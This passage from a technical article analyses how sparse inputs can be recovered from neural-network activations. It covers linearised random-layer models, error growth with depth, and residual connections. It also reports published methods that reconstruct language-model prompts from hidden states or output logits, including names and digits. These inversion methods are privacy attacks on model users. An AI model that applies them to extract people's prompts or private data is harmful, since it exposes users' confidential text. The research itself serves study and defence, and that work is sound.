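In all these examples, $x^*$ contains no false features, which is true whenever the entries of $W$ are independent with mean zero. The weight on an absent feature is then independent of $h_i$, so that feature's entry in $x^*$ is zero. Genzel and Kutyniok use this to show that the Lasso can still identify active features when it gets their strengths wrong, although it may miss some, as $x^*$ does for the sign function. Genzel and Stollenwerk extend this kind of result to all supports of a given size at once, provided every active feature has a large enough effect on the output.

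Adding a random shift to each neuron's input can make a sign layer linear on average. Suppose neuron $i$ outputs $\Delta\,\mathrm{sign}(u_i + \tau_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is drawn uniformly between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. If $|u_i| \le \Delta$, the output averages exactly $u_i$ over the possible shifts. This technique, called dithering, recovers both the direction and the scale of $x$ if $\Delta$ grows slowly with the width, and it doesn't require Gaussian weights. Biases that differ between neurons could have a similar effect in a network, but training does not make them uniformly random.

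### Trained weights

Training does not enforce any of the conditions in these theorems, and the first to fail is independence between the rows of $W$. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$ because each output supplies new information about $x$. If training produces many neurons with nearly the same weights, the layer is effectively narrower. If every neuron has an exact copy, a layer of width 4,096 is no better than one of width 2,048.

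The averaging argument for most inputs also fails, as Vompa's theorem does, because training adjusts the weights to common inputs. The weights then depend on the inputs, so the remainder can correlate with the columns of particular absent features. When it does, the solver will include those features in its solution, however wide the layer is.

The relation can also help. If the weights and the entries of $x$ are all non-negative, a ReLU without a negative bias never sets anything to zero. The layer is then exactly linear on these inputs, with $\mu = 1$ and no remainder, which is better than any result for random weights.

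In other cases, training destroys the information that a solver would need. A neuron with a weight of 1 on each of two on-off features and a bias of $-1$ outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. This is useful if the network's task depends on whether the features occur together. But if every neuron connected to the first feature works this way, the feature does not affect $h$ when it occurs alone, and neither the Lasso nor any other method can recover it.

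## Why the linear assumption weakens with depth

After one random ReLU layer, $h$ consists of a part that is linear in $x$ and a remainder that acts like noise. Each further layer transforms both parts linearly and adds another remainder, so the share of $h$ that is linear in $x$ falls with every layer.

### Fresh noise at every layer

Take a network with $L$ layers, $h_0 = x$ and $h_\ell = f(W_\ell h_{\ell-1})$, whose last output $h_L$ is the activation vector $h$. The entries of each $W_\ell$ are independent Gaussians, and $r_\ell$ is the variance of the numbers that enter $f$ at layer $\ell$. Each layer has its own linear coefficient and remainder, which reduce to the earlier $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ when $r_\ell = 1$:

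$$\mu_\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(u)\,u]}{r_\ell}, \qquad \sigma_\ell^2 = \mathbb{E}f(u)^2 - r_\ell\,\mu_\ell^2, \qquad u \sim N(0, r_\ell).$$

We also subtract a constant from $f$ at each layer so that its output averages zero. According to Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, the activations then have nearly the same covariances as those of a linear network with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_\ell$ at each layer:

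$$h_\ell = \mu_\ell W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + \sigma_\ell\,\xi_\ell.$$

Two neurons in the same layer have weight vectors nearly at right angles, so the numbers that enter $f$ have a small covariance $c$, of order $1/\sqrt d$. Expanding the covariance of the two outputs in powers of $c$ gives $\mu_\ell^2 c$ plus terms of order $1/d$. The linear parts account for $\mu_\ell^2 c$, so the remainders are almost uncorrelated, like independent noise with variance $\sigma_\ell^2$. For a single layer, *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) also explains the equivalence by matching means and covariances.

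Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h = Ax + z, \qquad A = (\mu_L W_L)\cdots(\mu_2 W_2)(\mu_1 W_1).$$

This is the linear inversion assumption again, with a product of matrices as the dictionary. The noise $z$ contains each layer's remainder, passed through the linear parts of all later layers.

Schröder and colleagues derived the covariances heuristically. They checked the formula on networks with two hidden layers, where the predicted eigenvalues closely matched those measured from 100,000 random inputs of dimension 1,000. *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2024) proves the formula for two layers and conjectures it for more. *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi, 2023) proves a related equivalence for any fixed number of layers: regression on the last layer's activations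 has asymptotically the same training error as regression on the noisy linear network's. The proof requires an odd $f$, such as tanh, which excludes the ReLU.

These results are about fitting a function to many inputs. None of them is a theorem about recovering one sparse $x$ from one $h$.

### A ReLU network, layer by layer

If we rescale the weights so that $r_\ell = 1$ at every layer, the output of a centred ReLU has variance 0.341. Of this, 0.25 is linear in the layer's input and the remaining 0.091 is not, so the linear share of one layer is $0.25/0.341 = 0.733$.

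In the second layer, the input to each neuron has variance 1, of which 0.733 comes from $x$ and 0.267 is noise from the first layer. The linear coefficient multiplies both variances by 0.25, giving 0.183 and 0.067, and the second layer adds 0.091 of new noise. The total is again 0.341, but the share that is linear in $x$ has fallen from 0.733 to 0.54. Every further layer multiplies the share by 0.733.

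The last two columns of the table use Thrampoulidis and colleagues' single-layer bound, $\sigma\sqrt{D/(d-D)}$, with the whole network's noise-to-signal ratio in place of $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. As before, 20 of the 65,536 possible inputs are active, so $D = 226$.

| Layers | Linear share | Noise-to-signal ratio | Error at width 4,096 | Width for a constant error, relative to one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
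| 1 | 0.733 | 0.36 | 15% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 22% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 2.5 | 38% | 7 |
| 8 | 0.084 | 11 | 80% | 30 |
| 12 | 0.024 | 40 | 153% | 110 |

At twelve layers the error bound is larger than the error of an estimate that is zero everywhere.

Centring has a large effect on these figures. A network that applies layer normalisation after each ReLU comes close to the table, since layer normalisation subtracts the average over the layer's neurons and rescales the result. A plain ReLU network does not subtract the average activations, so they act as biases in the next layer. These biases grow relative to the part that varies with $x$, so more and more neurons are almost always on or almost always off. Neurons that are always on are linear, and those that are always off add no noise. A similar calculation for a plain network, with each neuron's own slope built into the dictionary, gives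 a linear share of about 0.30 after eight layers instead of 0.084. The width needed for a constant error is then about 6 times that of one layer, instead of 30 times.

### How far to trust the width estimate

The error bound for one layer depends on $\sqrt{D/d}$ times the square root of the noise-to-signal ratio. $D$ depends on the sparsity of $x$ and the number of possible inputs, but not on depth. To keep the error constant, the width $d$ must therefore grow roughly in proportion to the noise-to-signal ratio, which is 30 times higher at eight layers than at one. In our example, getting the error back to 15% would take about 117,000 dimensions. A layer that wide could give each of the 65,536 possible inputs its own dimension, without superposition.

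This estimate combines a formula for the covariances of a deep network with an error bound for a single layer, and nobody has proved that the combination is valid.

As in a single layer, the network's output $h$ depends on $W_1$ only through $W_1x$, so an absent input's column of $W_1$ has no influence on $h$. That input's column of $A$ is the product of the later weights and this unused random column, so its inner product with $h$ averages exactly zero, whatever the later layers do. In a random network of any depth, the remainder therefore makes the estimate noisier but does not favour any particular absent input.

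With more than one layer, $A$ loses the conditioning it had in the single-layer case. The single-layer theorems, including recent ones such as that in *Uniform Recovery of Structured Signals from Nonlinear Observations* (2026), assume that the rows of the known matrix are independent standard Gaussian vectors. With several layers, $A$ is a product of matrices, $A = \mu_L W_L B$, where $B$ is the linear part of all the earlier layers. For fixed $B$, the rows of $A$ are still independent and Gaussian, but their covariance is proportional to $B^\top B$. Plan and Vershynin allow such correlations and bound their effect by the condition number of the covariance matrix. Here $B^\top B$ has 65,536 rows and a rank of at most 4,096, so its condition number is infinite and the bound is useless.

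We can estimate how uneven $A$ is from the effective number of directions it uses, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$. This equals 4,096 when the eigenvalues are all the same and 1 when only one is nonzero. Random matrix theory gives about 3,900 for a single Gaussian matrix with 4,096 rows and 65,536 columns, but only about 510 for eight layers of width 4,096. Input differences along the weak directions hardly change $h$, so a little noise can hide them. The factor of 30 does not include this loss, so it is probably too low for centred ReLU networks whose layers all have the same width. Wider intermediate layers would make $A$ behave more like a single Gaussian matrix.

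### Why the noise can shrink while recovery gets harder

Schröder and colleagues (2023) report that in tanh networks the total effective noise decreases with depth. The signal decreases faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio still falls, which is consistent with the table.

Tanh shrinks its inputs, and nothing in these networks scales them up again. If the first layer's inputs have variance 1 and the weights preserve variance, the first layer's output has signal variance 0.367 and noise variance 0.027. After the second layer, the signal variance falls to 0.214 and the noise variance to 0.023. The noise variance has fallen by 18%, but the noise-to-signal ratio has risen from 0.075 to 0.105.

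Schröder and colleagues studied how noise affects the training of a final linear readout. The absolute size of the noise matters there because the readout has a fixed penalty. For recovering $x$, only the ratio of noise to signal matters, because rescaling $h$ and $\lambda$ together leaves the support unchanged.

The noise-to-signal ratio cannot fall in this model, because each layer multiplies the existing signal and noise by the same factor and then adds more noise. How fast the ratio rises depends on $f$ and on the scale of the inputs. The second tanh layer adds less noise than the first because its inputs are smaller, and tanh is nearly linear close to zero. For the same reason, a deep tanh network can still be almost linear if its weights are small.

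Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found that the same ratio determines the best penalty in a related problem, learning the output of a deep random network from examples. They used ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, and the best penalty was exactly the noise-to-signal ratio of the equivalent noisy linear model. When the number of examples is proportional to the input dimension, their formulas imply that no algorithm can predict the network's output better than linear regression with this penalty.

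### Residual connections

Each layer of a transformer applies a nonlinear function, called a branch, to its input and adds the result to that input: $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + g_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. The running sum is called the residual stream. The recursion above covers only plain networks, but we can repeat the calculation for transformers under the same assumptions.

Suppose that each branch is a random centred ReLU layer whose output has a tenth of the variance of the stream it joins. With independent random weights, the branch output is uncorrelated with the stream, so the variances add. If the stream has variance 1 and a linear share $s$, the new variance is 1.1. The linear signal was $s$, and the branch adds $0.1 \times 0.733\,s$. The linear share therefore becomes

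$$s \times \frac{1 + 0.0733}{1.1} = 0.976\,s.$$

After twelve such layers, the share is about 0.75, compared with 0.024 in the plain network. The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.34, slightly below that of a single plain ReLU layer. On this estimate, recovering $x$ after twelve residual layers requires no more width than recovering it after one plain ReLU layer.

The linear share depends heavily on the size of the branches, and also on their number. If each branch adds half the variance of the stream instead of a tenth, the share after twelve layers is 0.33. Transformer layers usually have two branches, one for attention and one for a small feed-forward network, so a model with 26 layers has 52. If each adds a tenth of the variance, the share after all 52 is 0.28.

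Residual connections also improve the conditioning of $A$. Each layer multiplies the signal by the identity plus a small random matrix, a sum that stretches different directions more evenly than a purely random square matrix does. By the measure used above, $A$ effectively uses about 1,500 directions after a linear embedding and twelve residual layers, compared with about 340 after twelve plain layers.

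### What the remainder contains

Cui and colleagues describe the noise in their model as a stand-in for the higher-order terms of the nonlinearity, which can be learnt only with more data. In simulations with two-layer target networks, where the number of examples was proportional to the square of the input dimension, a trained neural network learnt the target with a mean squared error of about $10^{-5}$. Linear regression still learnt only the best linear approximation.

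For one ReLU layer with Gaussian weights, the quadratic term in the expansion of the ReLU accounts for about 88% of the remainder's variance after centring. Squaring $w_i^\top x$ produces a product $x_jx_l$ for every pair of active inputs. With 20 equally strong inputs, these products account for 83% of the remainder's variance. Each pair adds its own fixed vector to $h$, proportional to the entrywise product of the two columns of $W$. The vector for one pair is about 18% as long as the vector for one input, but 20 active inputs form 190 pairs.

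The pair terms resemble noise when there are too many of them to tell apart. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, studied a case where they don't. They let the width of a random layer and the number of training examples grow with the square of the input dimension, as does the number of pairs. They trained a linear readout to predict a quantity that depends on a single direction of the input. Replacing the activations with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance predicted the wrong error whenever the training loss or the test loss was not a squared error. Adding a small non-Gaussian component, for the square of the input along that direction, corrected the predicted error. Matching covariances is therefore not always enough, and applying these results to the Lasso requires further caution because they are for squared penalties,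 while the Lasso uses an L1 penalty.

### An interaction that looks like a third input

In a small network, a single pair can be as strong as the inputs themselves. Consider two on-off inputs and the activations

$$h = \big(x_1,\ x_2,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big).$$

The first input alone gives $(1,0,0)$ and the second alone gives $(0,1,0)$. A linear map would give $(1,1,0)$ for both together, but the network gives $(1,1,1)$. The third neuron is active only when both inputs are present, so together they add a direction that neither adds alone.

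Now suppose the dictionary has a third column, $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, for another input that is absent. The three columns are linearly independent, so $h = (1,1,1)$ has only one exact solution, $(0,0,1.73)$. Basis pursuit returns the absent input and misses both inputs that were present. The Lasso returns the same wrong support for every $\lambda$ below 1.73.

Reconstruction error does not reveal the mistake here. The wrong explanation reproduces $h$ perfectly, while the best explanation using only the first two columns leaves a third of the squared length of $h$ unexplained. Without the third column in the dictionary, the Lasso would have found the correct support. A larger dictionary is therefore riskier in this respect, because it is more likely to contain a column close to some interaction.

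The mistake can also be partial. If both inputs have strength 0.8, then $h = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6)$ and basis pursuit returns $(0.2, 0.2, 1.04)$. This solution includes the true inputs, but at a quarter of their actual strength, and the false input is about five times as strong as either recovered value. If both inputs have strength 0.5 or less, the third neuron stays off and recovery is exact.

### Exactly linear, but only locally

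The last case works because a ReLU network is piecewise affine. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the whole network is a fixed matrix plus a constant:

$$h = Jx + c, \qquad J = D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1,$$

where $D_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on in layer $\ell$ and a 0 for each that is off. $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to $x$. Within one activation pattern there is no remainder at all, and the columns of $J$ are the correct dictionary.

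In the small example, the pattern changes where $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. Below that line, the columns for the two inputs are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Above it, they are $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the constant is $(0,0,-1)$. When both inputs are on, subtracting the constant from $h$ leaves $(1,1,2)$, the sum of the two new columns. Basis pursuit then recovers both inputs, even if $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ is still in the dictionary.

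Using this dictionary requires knowing the activation pattern, which depends on the unknown $x$. For a single ReLU layer, we can read the pattern from $h$, because a neuron is on exactly when its output is positive. About half of the outputs then give exact linear equations for $x$, while each of the others only implies that some combination of the inputs was not positive. In a deeper network, we can read the last layer's pattern from $h$, but not those of earlier layers.

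Small changes to the input also change the pattern. In a random layer without biases, the share of neurons that switch is the angle between the old and new inputs, divided by 180 degrees. Removing one of 20 equally strong inputs turns $x$ by about 13 degrees and switches 7% of the neurons in the first layer, or 294 out of 4,096. Turning $x$ by only about 0.04 degrees switches one neuron there on average. In the centred ReLU network from the table, the effect of removing the input grows from layer to layer, and about 21% of the neurons in the eighth layer switch.

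Outside its region, the local dictionary is no longer exact, but it can still be far more accurate than the global one. The first neurons to switch are those whose inputs were close to zero, so ignoring the switch causes only small errors. If we remove one of the 20 inputs and keep using the old Jacobian, the error in the first layer is about 0.7% of the layer's variance, compared with 27% for the global linear fit. But if we take the Jacobian at an unrelated input, its predictions are no better than predicting zero for every output. A Jacobian is therefore useful for improving a guess that is already mostly right, but not for making the first guess. For smooth activation functions such as GELU, no region is exactly affine, so the Jacobian is an approximation everywhere.

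### What the random model leaves out

The recursion describes feed-forward networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Sparse inputs in a language model are neither Gaussian nor independent, since some topics tend to occur together. *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) notes that all the equivalence results it surveys require the features or the data points to be at most weakly correlated. The recursion also omits attention, which multiplies activations from different positions together and so creates interactions directly instead of through the curvature of $f$.

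The most important omission is training. Schröder and colleagues (2024) extended the recursion to correlated weights and applied it without proof to trained networks by inserting the trained weights into the formulas. In one test, they trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,400 examples with Gaussian inputs that matched the mean and variance of handwritten-digit images. They then refitted only the final readout, and the formulas predicted its test error well. After enough training, this readout outperformed linear regression on the raw input, although the network's features were effectively a linear map plus noise. Training had changed which directions the map amplified and how the noise was distributed.

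They attribute the agreement to "lazy" training, in which a network's feature map stays effectively linear, and say their framework describes only some neural networks. They also measured how well a readout predicts a label, which is a weaker test than recovering every active input from $h$.

Outside that regime, training may lower the linear share by making the interactions that the task depends on much stronger than those in a random layer. It may also raise the share in a residual network, which can carry some inputs through many layers almost unchanged if later layers use them. As in a single trained layer, the remainder can line up with the columns of absent inputs, and extra width does not remove the resulting error.

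## Inverting the nonlinear network itself

Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on a guess of the input $x$, compare the output with $h$, and correct the guess. This method doesn't require approximating the whole network with a single matrix. Let $F$ be the feature map, so that $h = F(x)$ apart from noise.

### Hard thresholding with a Jacobian

Iterative hard thresholding alternates a gradient step with keeping the $k$ largest entries, and it carries over to nonlinear maps almost unchanged. Blumensath (2012), in *Compressed Sensing with Nonlinear Observations and Related Nonlinear Optimisation Problems*, uses the update

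$$x^{(t+1)} = H_k\!\left(x^{(t)} + \eta\,J_t^\top\big(h - F(x^{(t)})\big)\right),$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian at the current guess and $H_k$ sets all but the $k$ largest entries to zero. The residual now comes from running the network, and the matrix changes at every step.

Take the small network from the previous section, with a third input that adds $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$:

$$F(x) = \big(x_1,\ x_2,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)\big) + x_3\,(1,1,1)/\sqrt3.$$

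The true input $(0.8, 0.8, 0)$ gives $h = (0.8, 0.8, 0.6)$, from which basis pursuit returned $(0.2, 0.2, 1.04)$. Both inputs produce $h$ in the real network, but the true input has one fewer non-zero entry. The linear model could not represent that the true input also produces $h$. With $k=2$ and $\eta = 1/4$, the iterates go from $(0.5, 0.6, 0)$ to $(0.70, 0.775, 0)$, then $(0.756, 0.813, 0)$, and eventually converge to $(0.8, 0.8, 0)$.

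When the algorithm starts at zero, its first step selects the absent third input and only one of the other two, and it settles at $(0.1, 0, 1.21)$ or $(0, 0.1, 1.21)$. The network's output there differs from $h$ by 0.14, so the user can at least see that the search failed.

Blumensath's guarantee has a condition on the Jacobian and one on the curvature of $F$. At every $k$-sparse point, the Jacobian must satisfy a form of RIP, multiplying the squared length of any difference between two $k$-sparse vectors by a factor between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The linear prediction must also be accurate:

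$$\|F(x_1) - F(x_2) - J_{x_1}(x_1 - x_2)\|_2^2 \le C\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2^2.$$

If $\beta \le 1/\eta < 1.5\alpha - 4C$, the algorithm converges to an estimate whose error is at most a constant times the noise.

These requirements are strict. When $F$ is linear, $C$ is zero and the condition amounts to $\delta_{2k} < 0.2$, compared with 0.414 for L1 minimisation. Even if every Jacobian preserved lengths perfectly, $C$ would have to stay below $\alpha/8$, so the linear prediction could be off by at most 35% of the predicted change. Blumensath's example is a sensor that slightly distorts each entry of $x$ before a linear map mixes them. If the linear map preserves lengths, his conditions hold when the slope of the distortion stays within about 8% of 1. A ReLU would fall outside this range wherever its slope is 0.

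A random ReLU layer therefore falls outside the theorem. With a width of 4,096 and half the neurons on, the squared lengths of combinations of 40 typical columns already vary by a factor of 1.76, more than the 1.5 allowed for $k = 20$. The curvature condition also fails for unrelated inputs, where $C$ is about $\alpha/2$ and the limit is $\alpha/8$, but it can hold for nearby inputs. If 20 inputs are equally strong, a guess can lack one of them, but not two, and still meet the limit.

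The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm may converge from further away. Still, the calculation suggests that for a single layer it is sensible to use the Lasso with the linear approximation for a first guess, then refine that guess with the real network. For 20 active inputs and a centred ReLU, the earlier bound on the Lasso's error was 15%, less than the 22% error from missing one input.

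### Undoing one layer at a time

A deep network is a sequence of simple steps, so one can also work backwards from $h$ and undo one layer at a time. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) does this for generators, which are networks that expand a short list of numbers into something larger, such as an image. In this setting, $x$ is short and dense rather than long and sparse.

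For one ReLU layer with weight rows $w_i$ and biases $b_i$, every input that produces $h$ satisfies

$$w_i^\top x + b_i = h_i \ \text{ if } h_i > 0, \qquad w_i^\top x + b_i \le 0 \ \text{ if } h_i = 0.$$

A linear program finds such an $x$ in polynomial time. The solutions form a convex region that may contain many points. This is a problem when there is another layer below, which may be able to produce only some of those points. With two layers, the set of inputs that produce a given output need not be convex. Lei and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete for a four-layer ReLU network.

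Inversion is usually easier when the weights are random and each layer has at least 2.1 times as many neurons as the layer below. About half of the neurons are on, and each of these gives an exact linear equation, so there are usually slightly more equations than unknowns and only one solution. Inverting the network then only requires solving one linear system per layer. The chance that too few neurons are on falls as the layers get larger. It is 22% with 100 unknowns and 210 neurons, and about 1% with 1,000 unknowns and 2,100 neurons.

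Noise complicates the choice of equations, since a small positive output may come from a neuron that was off. Lei and colleagues allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$. An output above $\varepsilon$ gives an equation that must hold to within $\varepsilon$, and a smaller one gives only an upper bound. If no $x$ satisfies all of these, the algorithm raises the tolerance. Their guarantee for random weights now requires each layer to be five times as wide as the one below, and the largest error in any entry of $x$ is at most

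$$\left(\frac2c\right)^{L}\varepsilon$$

after $L$ layers, where $c \le 2$ is a constant that limits how far a layer can shrink a vector. If $c = 1$, the bound doubles with each layer: 4 times the noise after two layers and 4,096 times after twelve. Enough neurons in every layer must also stand out clearly from the noise, and the error that builds up on the way down makes this harder to satisfy.

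In tests on random networks with 20 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 500 outputs, the recovery error grew almost in proportion to the noise. The linear programs did about as well as gradient descent on the input and had fewer bad outliers. On a generator trained on handwritten digits, gradient descent almost never found the best solution.

### When the hidden layers are sparse

A network whose layers grow fivefold is the opposite of superposition, where 65,536 possible inputs enter a layer of width 4,096. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (Aberdam, Simon and Elad, 2020) sets a requirement on the number of active neurons instead of the width. Every hidden ReLU layer produces a vector with many zeros, so sparse recovery applies inside the network.

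Let $s_i$ be the number of neurons that are on in layer $i$. The active neurons of layer $i+1$ supply $s_{i+1}$ linear equations for the activations of layer $i$. By the same argument as for a sparse $x$, those equations have at most one solution with $s_i$ non-zeros if every $2s_i$ columns are independent. For random weights this holds when

$$s_{i+1} \ge 2s_i,$$

so the number of active neurons must at least double from layer to layer. For trained weights, the condition involves the spark of the weight matrix restricted to any $s_{i+1}$ rows, which is at least as hard to compute as the spark itself.

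For a sparse $x$, one layer easily meets the condition of having at least twice as many active neurons as its input has non-zeros. A random ReLU layer of width 4,096 has about 2,048 active neurons, enough to determine any input with up to 1,024 non-zeros. A second layer, however, would need 4,096 active neurons to recover those 2,048, which at the same width means every neuron. An input with 20 non-zeros would meet the condition through eight layers only if the active counts rose at least as fast as 40, 80, 160 and so on, up to 5,120. The condition ignores the information in the zeros, so a network that fails it may still be invertible. In simulations by Aberdam and colleagues, it predicted well which random networks were invertible.

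Their algorithm, layered basis pursuit, solves a Lasso problem for the last hidden layer, keeps only the rows that belong to its support, and solves another Lasso problem for the layer below. Plain least squares recovers the dense input at the bottom. L1 minimisation thus remains useful in a deep network, with each layer's own weights as the dictionary in place of one matrix for the whole network. The guarantee covers trained weights, provided that

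$$s_i < \frac{1}{3M_i},$$

where $M_i$ is the largest coherence of the weight matrix over all choices of $s_{i+1}$ rows. Without noise, recovery is then exact. With noise, each layer multiplies the error bound by $4.2\sqrt{s_i}$ divided by the length of the shortest column. For 100 active neurons and columns of length 1, that is a factor of 42 per layer, so a few layers are enough to make the guarantee empty.

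A second version adds the inequalities from the neurons that are off and requires activations to be non-negative. It inverted trained image generators better than gradient descent did.

### Why different prompts give different activations

None of these theorems covers attention or layer normalisation. However, text has an advantage over real-valued inputs because each position holds one of a finite list of tokens, and a program can test them one by one. This works only if different prompts produce different activations, which Nikolaou and colleagues prove for the activation vector at the last position.

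The proof treats the distance between the activation vectors of two prompts as a function of the network's weights. With smooth components such as GELU, that function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, for example by making an attention head attend to the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same activations. A step of gradient descent is also an analytic map, and except on a negligible set of weights, it can't map a set of positive volume into one of volume zero, so training preserves the result.

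The result would fail if two tokens had identical embeddings, because every later layer would then produce the same activations for both. The proof also excludes ReLU networks, where different inputs can turn off the same neurons and so produce identical activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from encyclopaedia articles, web text and code, about five billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through and 0.620 apart after the last layer. Distances also grew with depth in the other models. This does not necessarily make deep layers more tolerant of noise, because activation vectors in transformers usually grow longer with depth too. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token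 to each. They compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.

### Recovering prompts from hidden states

Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the activation vectors at every position of one layer. In a language model that reads from left to right, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens, so the algorithm can recover the tokens in order, one at a time. Recovering ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 then takes at most about 500,000 trials, instead of a search through $10^{47}$ possible prompts. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first.

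Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them ordinary sentences and 10 random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to four bits, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

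For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, SIPIT's running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. The linear share of $h$ falls with depth, but SIPIT runs the actual layers, so its prediction includes the nonlinear part that the Lasso leaves as a remainder.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes a slower alternative, also for GPT-2 small. At each position, the algorithm optimises a continuous vector in place of the token's embedding until the network reproduces the observed activation vector. It then looks up the nearest real tokens, tests them in order of distance, and selects one that matches.

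With 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, the method recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. The paper attributes the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the rate was about 84%, so the extra steps probably account for about half the gain. Ten thousand candidates are also a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which makes the method somewhat closer to brute force.

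Most failures involved very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the stand-in leads to the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms have more distinctive embeddings, and the method recovered them almost perfectly. This is a privacy risk, since these are the sensitive parts of a text.

Running the network on the chosen token reveals most mistakes, without any knowledge of the original text. For a correct prompt, the squared error stays around $10^{-11}$. After a wrong token it jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude higher than for a correct prompt. On 100 shared prompts, SIPIT was still more accurate and faster, with 100% exact recovery at 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 96% at 30.6 seconds.

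### Recovering prompts from outputs

Someone outside the company that runs a model rarely sees its hidden states. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) instead start from the model's output, either the generated text or the logits (the scores the model gives to every possible next token). They still need the model's weights. The logits after the last token depend on the whole prompt, so the search for the prompt no longer splits into one small problem per position.

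Their algorithm, SODA, searches over the one-hot representation of the prompt, the same sparse $x$ as in input recovery. It replaces each list of 0s and a single 1 with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and adjusts these by gradient descent. An L1 penalty would have no effect because the weights' absolute values always add up to 1, so SODA encourages sparsity with a sharp softmax, which concentrates the weight on a few tokens. At every step, the algorithm also rounds the weights to real tokens and stops if they reproduce the output. Periodic restarts help it escape bad solutions.

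On TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, SODA recovered 79.5% of 10,000 random prompts of one to ten tokens, while the best competing method recovered 19.7%. SODA's recovery rate fell from 98.5% at five tokens to 13.6% at ten. Real text was easier to recover, with rates of 87.6% for Reddit comments and 95.7% for stories like those in the training data.

The following results are all for GPT-2 small.

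| Method | Observed | Prompts | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues | Hidden states at every position | 100 of 20 tokens, mostly sentences | 100% |
| Continuous search, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* | Last-layer states at every position | 200 of 10 tokens, web text | 97.5% |
| SODA, Skapars and colleagues | Next-token logits | 1,000 of 5 random tokens | 93.7% |
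| SODA, Skapars and colleagues | Next-token logits | 1,000 of 10 random tokens | 0.2% |

Model size did not reliably predict how hard a model was to invert. SODA did about as well on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 as on the small version, but worse on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which is smaller than the larger GPT-2 and has three times its vocabulary.

With only 25 tokens of generated text and no logits, recovery on TinyStories fell to 3.6%. Many prompts lead to the same text, so the text may not identify the original prompt. With logits, Skapars and colleagues found no wrong prompt that matched the output. A failed search is harder to interpret, because it could mean that no such prompt exists, that the search needed more time, or that the user, who has to specify the prompt's length in advance, chose the wrong length. On 5,000 prompts of 15 to 24 tokens that contained invented personal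 data, SODA recovered no prompt exactly, though it found 139 of the private tokens, less than 1%.

### Injective, stably invertible, linearly invertible

"Invertible" can refer to three properties, and confusing them causes much of the apparent conflict between these results and the limits of L1 recovery.

A feature map is *injective* if different inputs always give different activations. It is *stably invertible* on sparse inputs if the activations are also well separated, with some $c > 0$ that is not too small such that

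$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \ge c\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for all $k$-sparse $x$ and $x'$. If the noise has length at most $\varepsilon$, every sparse input that fits $h$ to within $\varepsilon$ then lies within $2\varepsilon/c$ of the true one. It is *linearly invertible*, in the sense that matters for the Lasso, if a sparse solver with one fixed dictionary recovers $x$.

The function $u^3$ is injective, but it is not stable near zero. The inputs 0.01 and 0.02 differ by 0.01, but their outputs differ by only 0.000007. A layer that outputs $|w_i^\top x|$ for many random $w_i$ is stable if $x$ has no negative entries, but its slope $\mu$ is zero, so the Lasso returns a vector close to zero. A linear layer can also be unstable, because two dictionary columns can be almost identical.

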